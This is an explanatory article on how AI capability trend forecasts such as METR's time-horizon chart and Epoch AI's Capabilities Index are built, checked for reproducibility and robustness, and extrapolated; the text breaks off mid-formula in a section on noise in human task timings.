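# Reproducibility and extrapolation risk in AI scaling and capability trend forecasts

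## How a trend forecast is made, step by step

To make a trend forecast, a forecaster collects past measurements of some quantity, fits a curve to them and extends the curve to later dates or larger scales. In artificial intelligence (AI), the quantity may be a score on a set of tests, the length of task a system can complete, or the error a system makes during training. The forecast has a reproducibility problem if another analyst cannot get the same curve from the same evidence. It also carries extrapolation risk, because a curve that describes the past well may not hold beyond the data.

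The most familiar example is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it in March 2025. Each point is an AI model. Its horizontal position is its release date and its height is its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that the model completes half the time. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, sits at 2 seconds; OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, sits at 110 minutes. The line through the points doubles every 207 days. Extended upwards, it reaches 167 hours, a month of human working time, around mid-2029. From this the paper concludes that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that now take people a month, if the results carry over to real work. (The paper is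 not quite consistent about its own margin: the introduction has mid-2028 to mid-2031, the closing discussion mid-2028 to mid-2030.)

METR has kept adding models to its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Since May 2026 the page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The one-month mark is about ten times that.

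### Seven steps from test runs to an event

Every trend forecast goes through the same seven steps. At each step, the forecaster makes at least one choice that another competent forecaster might make differently. Most of the examples come from METR's chart.

1. Measure. METR ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of the same tasks. One choice is how to average the human times. METR takes the geometric mean, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. One of the paper's main authors, in a later METR note, reckoned that the ordinary arithmetic mean would come out about 25% higher.
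2. Convert to a score. Some tasks yield a grade, not a pass or a fail, so METR sets a threshold for each one, meant to match human performance, and counts anything that reaches it as a success. Where to put the threshold is a choice.
3. Combine. A fitted curve turns a model's successes and failures on all tasks into one number, the time horizon. Here the choice is the success rate. At 80% the horizons are four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they double at nearly the same pace (204 days).
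4. Select the points. METR fits its trend to models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. The choice with most leverage is the starting year: a fit to the 2024–2025 models alone brings the one-month date forward to about 2027, but only seven models support it.
5. Fit a curve. METR chose exponential growth, after finding that a linear and a hyperbolic curve fitted the data to March 2025 much worse.
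6. Extend it. The choice is how far. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a forecast built on METR's data, leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and then runs the line up to 2,000 hours, a working year. That is at least 125 times anything in the fit.
7. Translate the result into an event. METR counts a month as 167 hours because people do not work around the clock. Someone who used the 720 hours of a 30-day calendar month would need 2.1 further doublings, or about 14 more months at METR's pace.

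These choices affect the forecast date by very different amounts. If the arithmetic mean raised every horizon by the same 25%, the line would move up but keep its slope, and the one-month date would come only 67 days sooner. Changing the starting year changes the slope and moves the date by roughly two years.

### Three kinds of chart

A major advantage of the time horizon is that laypeople can understand its unit. But someone has to time people on every task, or at least estimate how long they would take.

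A composite index avoids that expense. It gives each model a single score calculated from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The leading example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can pool many benchmarks because its scores don't have to correspond to an outside unit, but that this also makes them harder to interpret.

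A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, from the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. The formula usually doesn't include time, so to predict a date, the forecaster also has to forecast how fast those inputs will grow.

### The statistical tools, on four imaginary models

All three kinds of chart share a few tools, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose four models come out a year apart.

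| Release (year) | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings above 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 |

On an ordinary axis, the first three points are close together near the bottom and the fourth is far above them. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so it plots the numbers in the last column. Forecasters like such axes because growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line.

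Least squares is the usual way to choose the line. For any candidate line, measure the vertical gap to each point, square the gaps and add them up; the winner has the smallest total. Here it is

height = −0.1 + 1.9 × year

with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4 and a total of 0.70. The slope is 1.9 doublings a year, so the doubling time is 12 / 1.9, or 6.3 months. Where a chart's axis runs in powers of ten, the doubling time is 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) divided by the slope. METR's 207 days corresponds to a slope of 0.53 powers of ten a year, or growth by a factor of 3.4.

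The bootstrap estimates how much that 6.3 months depends on which four models happened to exist. A forecaster draws four models at random from the original four, allowing repeats, refits the line, and repeats the process thousands of times. Drawing the models from years 0, 1, 1 and 2 gives a doubling time of 8 months; years 0, 2, 3 and 3 give 6 months; and years 2, 2, 3 and 3 give 4 months. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is a 95% bootstrap interval.

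Such an interval reflects only the uncertainty in what the analyst resampled. This is easy to miss in a published chart, where intervals that measure different things can look alike. Kwa and colleagues resampled task families, then tasks within them, then individual runs, 10,000 times, and got an interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* also uses 10,000 draws, but it resamples models, and it notes that its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

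The choice of what to resample also explains how a trend can be more certain than the individual estimates behind it. The METR note gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is wide, but a set of tasks that happens to be too easy raises the estimates for all the models together, so much of the error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

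Cross-validation tests a curve on data left out of the fit. In the toy example, a line fitted without the year-2 model predicts 16 minutes for that model, against an actual 8. A line fitted without the year-3 model predicts 25 minutes for it, against an actual 64. Only the second test resembles a forecast, because it extends the line past the last fitted point. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted success on each group from the other four. This is a good test of the curve that yields a time horizon, but it doesn't test the trend over time because their fit doesn't use release dates.

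Last, a fitted line can have two kinds of interval around it. Midway through the toy data, at year 1.5, the line is at 6.7 minutes. The standard formulas give a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 16 minutes, which is a range for the line itself. The 95% prediction interval, which is a range for one new model released at that moment, runs from 0.9 to 48 minutes. It is wider because single models would scatter around the line even if we knew exactly where the line was. Both intervals are this wide because the toy data has only four points. The distinction matters for forecasts because a single model can reach one month before the trend does. For example, o3 lay well above METR's long-run trend. METR gets its range for the one-month date by repeatedly perturbing the data and extrapolating again, so the range is closer to a confidence interval. Kwa and colleagues add that this range leaves out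 most of their real uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real ones.

### Same data, new data, other methods

People who say that a forecast "holds up" may mean any of three things, which the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes. Reproducibility means getting consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each using its own data. According to the report, a reproduction should in many cases match the original almost bit for bit, whereas a replication may succeed only to a degree. Generalizability is the extent to which a result applies in other contexts or populations.

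Robustness is a separate question of whether the finding persists when one analyses the data in another reasonable way. *How to Produce, Identify, and Motivate Robust Psychological Science* gives typical examples, such as keeping or dropping outliers and transforming or not transforming a skewed variable.

A single study can reproduce a finding from the original data but fail to replicate it in a different dataset. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* re-examined a well-known finding that psychologists who shared their data made fewer statistical errors. It reproduced the original numbers from the original data. Most alternative analyses agreed with them, though one of the two results did not hold under a different but quite standard estimate of variance. The finding did not replicate in another dataset.

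METR's chart has had all three kinds of check, in part. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can reproduce the analysis. This gives only limited assurance, because rerunning the code also reproduces any mistakes in it. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, and the correction changed its measurements.

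Replications have reproduced the shape of the trend reasonably well, but its speed less well. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new horizons generally fell inside the old intervals. Those intervals are wide, so this is a fairly lenient test. Kwa and colleagues had already tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of software repairs. Growth again looked exponential, but the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from the benchmark's estimates of how long humans take, which seem too short for the easiest repairs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is closer to a test of generalizability because it covers other domains, including self-driving and computer use. METR concludes that the trends are similar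 across domains but the horizon lengths differ, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

The best evidence on robustness comes from Nguyen and Fithian. They first re-created the chart from METR's public data, using a variant of the method that METR had tried in a research note. They then relaxed METR's assumption about how difficulty rises with task length. For models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the estimates changed substantially and some fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, so individual horizons in that range are not robust. However, Nguyen and Fithian say that they do not challenge the exponential growth.

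No amount of such checking makes the future resemble the past. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed for the research organisation RAND the ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. They credit trend extrapolation with starting from observable data, and note that similar methods did reasonably well for computer chips. But the method assumes continuity, so it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and it is unclear how the things one can measure relate to general intelligence. They also complain that influential forecasting models mostly come from single teams and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them or vary their assumptions. For METR's chart that is now too harsh. (The review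 is not a systematic one, and language models drafted most of its text under human checking, so it is better as a guide to the debate than as evidence in it.)

The checks can show how much of a forecast comes from the data and how much from the forecaster. In an example from the RAND review, AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if METR's longer trend continues, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend does. Both dates come from the same chart, and they differ because of where the forecaster chose to start the trend line.

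## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

A single benchmark can track progress for only a short time. While it is new, most models score close to 0%, so the scores don't distinguish weak models from very weak ones. Once most models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between strong models. Epoch AI estimates that saturation takes one to three years. GPT-2 would get nothing right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

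A chart that covers many years needs many benchmarks. But old and new models are rarely tested on the same ones, so whoever builds the chart has to decide how scores on different benchmarks compare.

### Why averaging standardised scores fails

The obvious remedy is to standardise the scores. This means subtracting the mean score of the models that took each benchmark, dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and then averaging each model's results. Suppose six models are each better than the one before, and the older three took an easy benchmark while the newer three took a hard one.

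| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (old) | 27% | – | −1 |
| B (old) | 50% | – | 0 |
| C (old) | 73% | – | +1 |
| D (new) | – | 27% | −1 |
| E (new) | – | 50% | 0 |
| F (new) | – | 73% | +1 |

The new generation scores the same as the old one, and F, the best of the six models, ties with C. Each benchmark is centred on the scores of the models that took it, so the subtraction removes any progress between the two groups.

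Some overlap helps, but only partly. Suppose C is also tested on the hard benchmark, where it scores 12%, and D on the easy one, where it scores 88%. The averages from A to F are now −1.22, −0.36, −0.28, 0.28, 0.36 and 1.22. The new models are ahead, but C has lost nearly all of its lead over B because its average now includes a low score on the hard benchmark. C beat B by 23 percentage points on the only benchmark they shared.

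### The Rosetta Stone model

To avoid this, one has to estimate how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how good each model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do so with one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens towards 0% and 100%. It is the link function, the assumed curve that connects a model's capability to its observed score.

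The slope α_b sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the public index built on this formula, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. The steeper benchmark better separates models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner.

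The six imaginary models show how models tested on both benchmarks place them on one scale. If both slopes are 1, C's 73% on the easy benchmark puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 12% on the hard one puts it 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark must be 3 units harder. D's scores of 88% and 27% also give 3. On this shared scale, the six models fall in equal steps from 0 to 5. A and F have no benchmark in common, so they can be compared only through C and D.

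Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores because it would do little to link the benchmarks. Then they estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a regularisation penalty. The fit has 253 free parameters, or about one for every five scores, and takes a few seconds.

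The results look sensible. Anthropic's Claude 2 scores 1.40, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models that led the field at release, capability rises by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The formula doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the roughly linear trend over time isn't built into it.

The formula is a version of item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. IRT normally uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. They point out that, as a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even with the same answers.

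They also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models still score near zero on these, and the curve is flat there, so a low score is weak evidence of how far a benchmark's difficulty exceeds a model's capability.

### How far the scores depend on the benchmarks

In the paper's appendices, the researchers vary most of the choices in this procedure. In one check, they dropped some of the benchmarks at random and refitted everything, repeating this 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the refits gave rates between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on any small group of benchmarks. But random dropping leaves the overall mix much as it was, so this check wouldn't reveal a bias common to most of the benchmarks. The researchers concede that their mix probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

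Another appendix tests for benchmark gaming by comparing benchmarks on which at least one major AI company has published its own result with those on which none has. It includes only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups are similarly hard. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37). But with nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

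Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimated rate to 0.42 units a year, a bigger change than most of the others. Requiring fewer benchmark scores per model changes little, apart from producing more outliers.

The assumption that one number can summarize a model's capability is harder to defend. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, where a model must identify where a picture was taken. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering. This version predicts held-out scores much better than a one-number version.

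A model with several axes is also much less stable than a single index. Only 6% of the cells in its data grid contain scores, and repeated runs initially produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human reference groups differently, which moved some forecast dates by years. For now, a single number may be about as much as such sparse data can support without added assumptions, even if it describes capability incorrectly.

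### Shift, stretch and the choice of anchors

Scores don't determine the zero point or the unit of the capability scale, however many are collected. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C_m − D_b unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit of their capability scale by convention, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one of its units equals roughly 24 index points.

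Changing the anchor can invalidate conclusions about the size of a trend's slope, but not about the ratio between slopes or the date of a break. With a break in April 2024, the paper's frontier trend has a slope of 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. In index points, the slopes are about 8.4 and 16.4 a year. The ratio is about 1.95 on both scales.

Percentage differences between capability scores are meaningless because a percentage needs a true zero, and Epoch AI's scale and the paper's scale both set zero by convention. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5 scores 150, which is 19% higher. On the paper's scale, they score 1.60 and 2.65, a 66% difference. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that absolute values and absolute slopes are meaningless by themselves, but that relative changes in slope show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

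In practice, re-anchoring can change the estimates, even though the algebra suggests it shouldn't. The penalty in the fit depends on the size of the parameters, so it changes when the scale is stretched. When Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks as the anchor, the estimates changed only slightly.

Anchors also affect how certain the scores look. The public index shows no uncertainty for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 because their scores are fixed by definition, not because their capabilities were measured perfectly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two. GPT-5.1, which scores close to an anchor, has a 90% interval of 148.6 to 150.8, while GPT-4's is 120.8 to 130.1.

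### The public index and its revisions

The public index now differs from the one in the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch has replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of one best value and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

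Before fitting, Epoch rescales the raw scores. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing earns 25%, so 25% becomes 0% and a raw 70% becomes 60%. Where a benchmark has known errors, the highest achievable score becomes 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a raw 40% on those tiers becomes about 70%. When a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses its best result on each benchmark.

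These decisions are reasonable, but they can substantially change a model's estimated capability. In the multiple-choice example, the raw score of 70% would put the model 0.85 logistic units above the benchmark's difficulty (before dividing by the slope), while the rescaled score of 60% puts it only 0.41 above.

Epoch fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. By September their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. These revisions of about a point and a half are small compared with the 90% intervals, which are more than five points wide. But they are larger than the one-point lead reported in June, and they equal five or six weeks of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about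 14 points a year.

A model's score can also depend on what counts as one model. An earlier Epoch table listed GPT-5 nano at 138.8 for its high reasoning setting. The September table, which has one combined entry per model, lists it at 141.1.

Independent rebuilds of the index also produce different values, even with the same two anchors. The four-axis project began by rebuilding the one-number index, and its values differed because it used a different set of benchmarks, treated each thinking setting as a separate test-taker, and included human results. In a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's staff said they would roughly try to keep the anchors where they are as benchmarks are added. All the other scores can still change, so anyone who wants to reproduce a forecast needs the table as it stood on the day of the forecast, not only the name of the index.

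### The link function

Changing the anchor shifts and rescales the whole index uniformly, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but changing the link function is more serious because it can stretch one part of the scale more than another.

Under a logistic curve, a score p corresponds to ln(p / (1 − p)) on the logit scale. Scores of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% are each about one logit apart, but the gains in raw accuracy are 15, 23, 23 and 15 points. Steady improvement on the logit scale therefore looks like acceleration in raw accuracy on a hard benchmark, where scores are low, and like a slowdown on an easy one, where scores are high.

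Data from several linked benchmarks do not necessarily reveal the right curve. As an alternative, Ho and colleagues tried a clipped line, in which the score rises in proportion to capability and stops at 0% and 100%. Here are the six models again, with both curves fitted to the same eight scores.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability, logistic curve | Capability, clipped line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
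| A | 27% | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | – | 1 | 23 |
| C | 73% | 12% | 2 | 46 |
| D | 88% | 27% | 3 | 61 |
| E | – | 50% | 4 | 84 |
| F | – | 73% | 5 | 107 |

Both curves reproduce every score exactly. With the logistic curve, progress is steady, with equal steps throughout. With the clipped line, the step from C to D is a third smaller than the others, and an analyst might report a slowdown between generations that comes entirely from the choice of curve. The overall rise from A to F looks much the same with either curve.

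Real scores are too noisy for a test of E on the easy benchmark to distinguish the logistic curve, which predicts 95%, from the clipped line, which predicts 100%. In the paper's comparison, both typically missed by about ten percentage points, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 for the logistic curve and 0.0095 for the clipped line. A well-placed clipped line is never more than about eight points from the logistic curve. Two other measures of fit slightly favoured the logistic curve.

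Ho and colleagues correctly conclude that the two curves perform similarly well. This supports the trend less than it seems to, because the curves may give different rates of progress at different times, and the data don't show which curve is right. The appendix compares how well the curves fit, but doesn't report whether the rate of progress still nearly doubles in 2024 with the clipped line.

There is a further alternative that no amount of data could rule out. Define a model's strength as S = e^C and a benchmark's resistance as H = e^D. The logistic formula then becomes

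score = S^α / (S^α + H^α)

and every prediction is identical. But the six models now have strengths of 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20, 55 and 148, so steady progress has become exponential growth. METR's time horizon has this second form, with minutes in place of S and H, which is one reason why the index rises in a straight line while the time horizon doubles and doubles again.

The *FAQ* calls the index linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140. This is true if one chooses to measure progress in logits. Any other scale that preserves order would rank the models the same way. A smooth rescaling would also preserve a perfectly sharp kink in the trend, including the ratio of speeds just before and just after it. However, it could remove a gradual bend, and with only a couple of dozen record-setting models, it is hard to tell a gradual bend from a sharp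 kink.

### Whether capability has a y-axis at all

In 2026 one critic went much further and argued that there is no good y-axis for AI capability. To say that progress is speeding up, one needs a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement. He argues that existing measures give at best a reliable ranking. A pupil with six marks out of ten is probably better at mathematics than a pupil with four, but the marks don't show that she is 50% better. Differences in test scores may not be proportional to differences in what the test measures, and those may not be proportional to differences in what people care about.

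The objection also applies to time horizons, even though minutes have a true zero. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 has one of about twelve. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this minor version update would have added more capability than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

The critic concedes that swapping the index's link function for another would hardly change the broad picture, since the scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. He objects mainly to the assumption that the same curve relates capability to score on every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. If the shape of the curve changed gradually from easier benchmarks to harder ones, the index could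 rise in a straight line while true progress was speeding up or slowing down.

He adds that designers build benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. The 2024 speed-up coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where such models are strong. By his calculation, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty in the fit. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from a shift in benchmarks towards the tasks the new models do best.

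The timing fits this account, as the critic says, but is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks could have steeper slopes because their questions are closer together in difficulty. The paper's check for gaming doesn't settle the question either, because it sorts benchmarks by whether companies publish their scores, not by how much reasoning the benchmarks require.

A commenter then asked what sensitivity analysis to run if the measure isn't robust. He suggested refitting the index with other common link functions to see whether the 2024 speed-up still appears. He also proposed scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or letting a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came before or after the model.

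The critic replied that the tests could be worth running, but that they would mainly be able to count against the scale. He expected the speed-up to survive a change of link function and to shrink only mildly with the older benchmarks, and he wouldn't take either result as proof that the scale was sound. If the speed-up vanished, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't. This position is a little convenient for him, since the result he expects would leave it untouched, but it is also fair, because a refit that gives every benchmark the same new curve still assumes that they all share one curve.

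The first of these refits would be easy, since the original code is public and runs in seconds. A simulation that the critic proposed in the same reply would test the disagreement more directly. It would let the curves differ from benchmark to benchmark and measure how much they have to differ before steady progress looks like a doubling of speed. Small differences being enough would put the 2024 acceleration in serious doubt, but the objection would be much weaker if it took distortions far larger than any visible in the actual scores.

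## Estimating a model's time horizon

Epoch AI has to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark in its index. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so its time horizon estimates depend on how well that time predicts how difficult the task is for a model.

### From attempts to a curve

Since January 2026, METR has used a suite of 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The suite includes 66 very short software tasks from SWAA, 157 software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, and five long machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. None of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours.

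METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, giving them broadly the same instructions as the AI. It averages the times of only the successful attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task usually has about four attempts, but 29% of the tasks have no valid human timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. The professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they are new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

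METR then fits one curve to each model's passes and fails:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the same logistic curve that Epoch AI uses. The values of h and the slope β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

To find the horizon at any other success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

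ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

At p = 0.8 the fraction is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A steeper slope brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Their ratio of about ten corresponds to a slope of 0.6.

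Both horizons come from the same two numbers, so they are not independent measurements. METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on tasks it usually fails, because those extra successes flatten the whole curve.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, whereas independent runs would produce such agreement only about 60% of the time. Eight runs on one task are therefore much less informative than single runs on eight different tasks.

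METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so that groups of similar tasks don't dominate the estimate. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much. The confidence interval comes from the three-stage bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts. Reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 fits.

### Why failing easy tasks can raise the estimate

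In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note in which Alexander Barry tested how much the estimates depend on choices like these. He began with the regularisation mistake that METR had just corrected. The old code applied a penalty proportional to β² when fitting the curve, which made the fitted curves slightly too shallow.

A shallower curve can raise or lower the 50% horizon, depending on where the data are. Nearly all the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so when its curve flattens, it pivots around those tasks and crosses 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the crossing moves to a shorter length. The mistake had therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

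Failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve in the same way. METR chooses h and β to make the observed results as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing a sum in which each failure adds −ln(1 − p), where p is the success rate that the curve predicts for that task.

| Predicted success rate | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 98% | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

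A single failure on a task that the curve rates as almost certain to succeed adds as much to the fitting loss as ten failures on tasks that it gives a 50% chance of success. But language models occasionally fail trivial tasks, for reasons that may have little to do with task length. When they do, minimizing the loss produces a shallower slope, which lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks. The shallower slope also raises the predicted success rate on tasks longer than any in the suite, where there are no results to check it against.

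Barry demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited model is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. By the formula above, the two models' curves cross at between five and six hours, where both predict a success rate of about 60%. The edited model's curve is steeper, so it predicts more success on tasks shorter than that and less on longer ones. Of all the models Barry tried this on, only Opus 4.6 had a substantial drop in its 50% horizon, probably because its horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

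The real Opus 4.6's curve does look too shallow. The critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) reports that the model had a 94% success rate on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours, while METR's curve predicts between 81% and 91% for those lengths.

### Other curves and other tasks

Barry tried about ten alternatives to METR's curve. Some cap the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others use an S-curve with thicker tails, or minimise squared errors, which limits the penalty for any one failure. A few drop the formula and smooth the observed success rates directly. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

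The most interesting alternative gives all models the same slope and lets only h vary. Barry compared the curves by cross-validation, leaving out one task family at a time. The shared-slope curve had the lowest error on both of his measures, although several others were close. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

This matters for Opus 4.6 because its own slope is unusually shallow. With the shared slope (about 0.84, judging by the horizons it produces), its 50% horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes, not 12 hours. The predicted success rate on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours also rises to between 85% and 95%, closer to the 94% the model achieved, so the 8-hour estimate is better supported.

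Changing the tasks can matter even more. METR has published the statements and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks, so a developer could train on them. Barry refitted the curves without these tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.5, the previous version, scored 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on four of them, while Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised information about the RE-Bench tasks. These tasks reward step-by-step optimisation, which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at. So 12 hours may be a valid result for this suite, but nearly five of those hours depend on a handful of tasks of one type.

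### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats the time a human takes on each task as exact, though it varies widely from person to person. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many tasks have few or no attempts.

Random errors of this size make the longest recorded times too long on average, because a task can rank among the longest in the suite either by being long or by being overestimated. When a strong model solves an overestimated task, its estimated horizon comes out too long. Barry's crudest check was to cap every task at 8 hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. They still exceeded 8 hours for some models, so the long horizons don't come only from a few absurd overestimates.

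His second check used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), a method that estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. Barry added random errors of known size to the human times, refitted the curve on 200 noisy datasets at each noise level, and recorded how the horizon changed. He then fitted

horizon with extra noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

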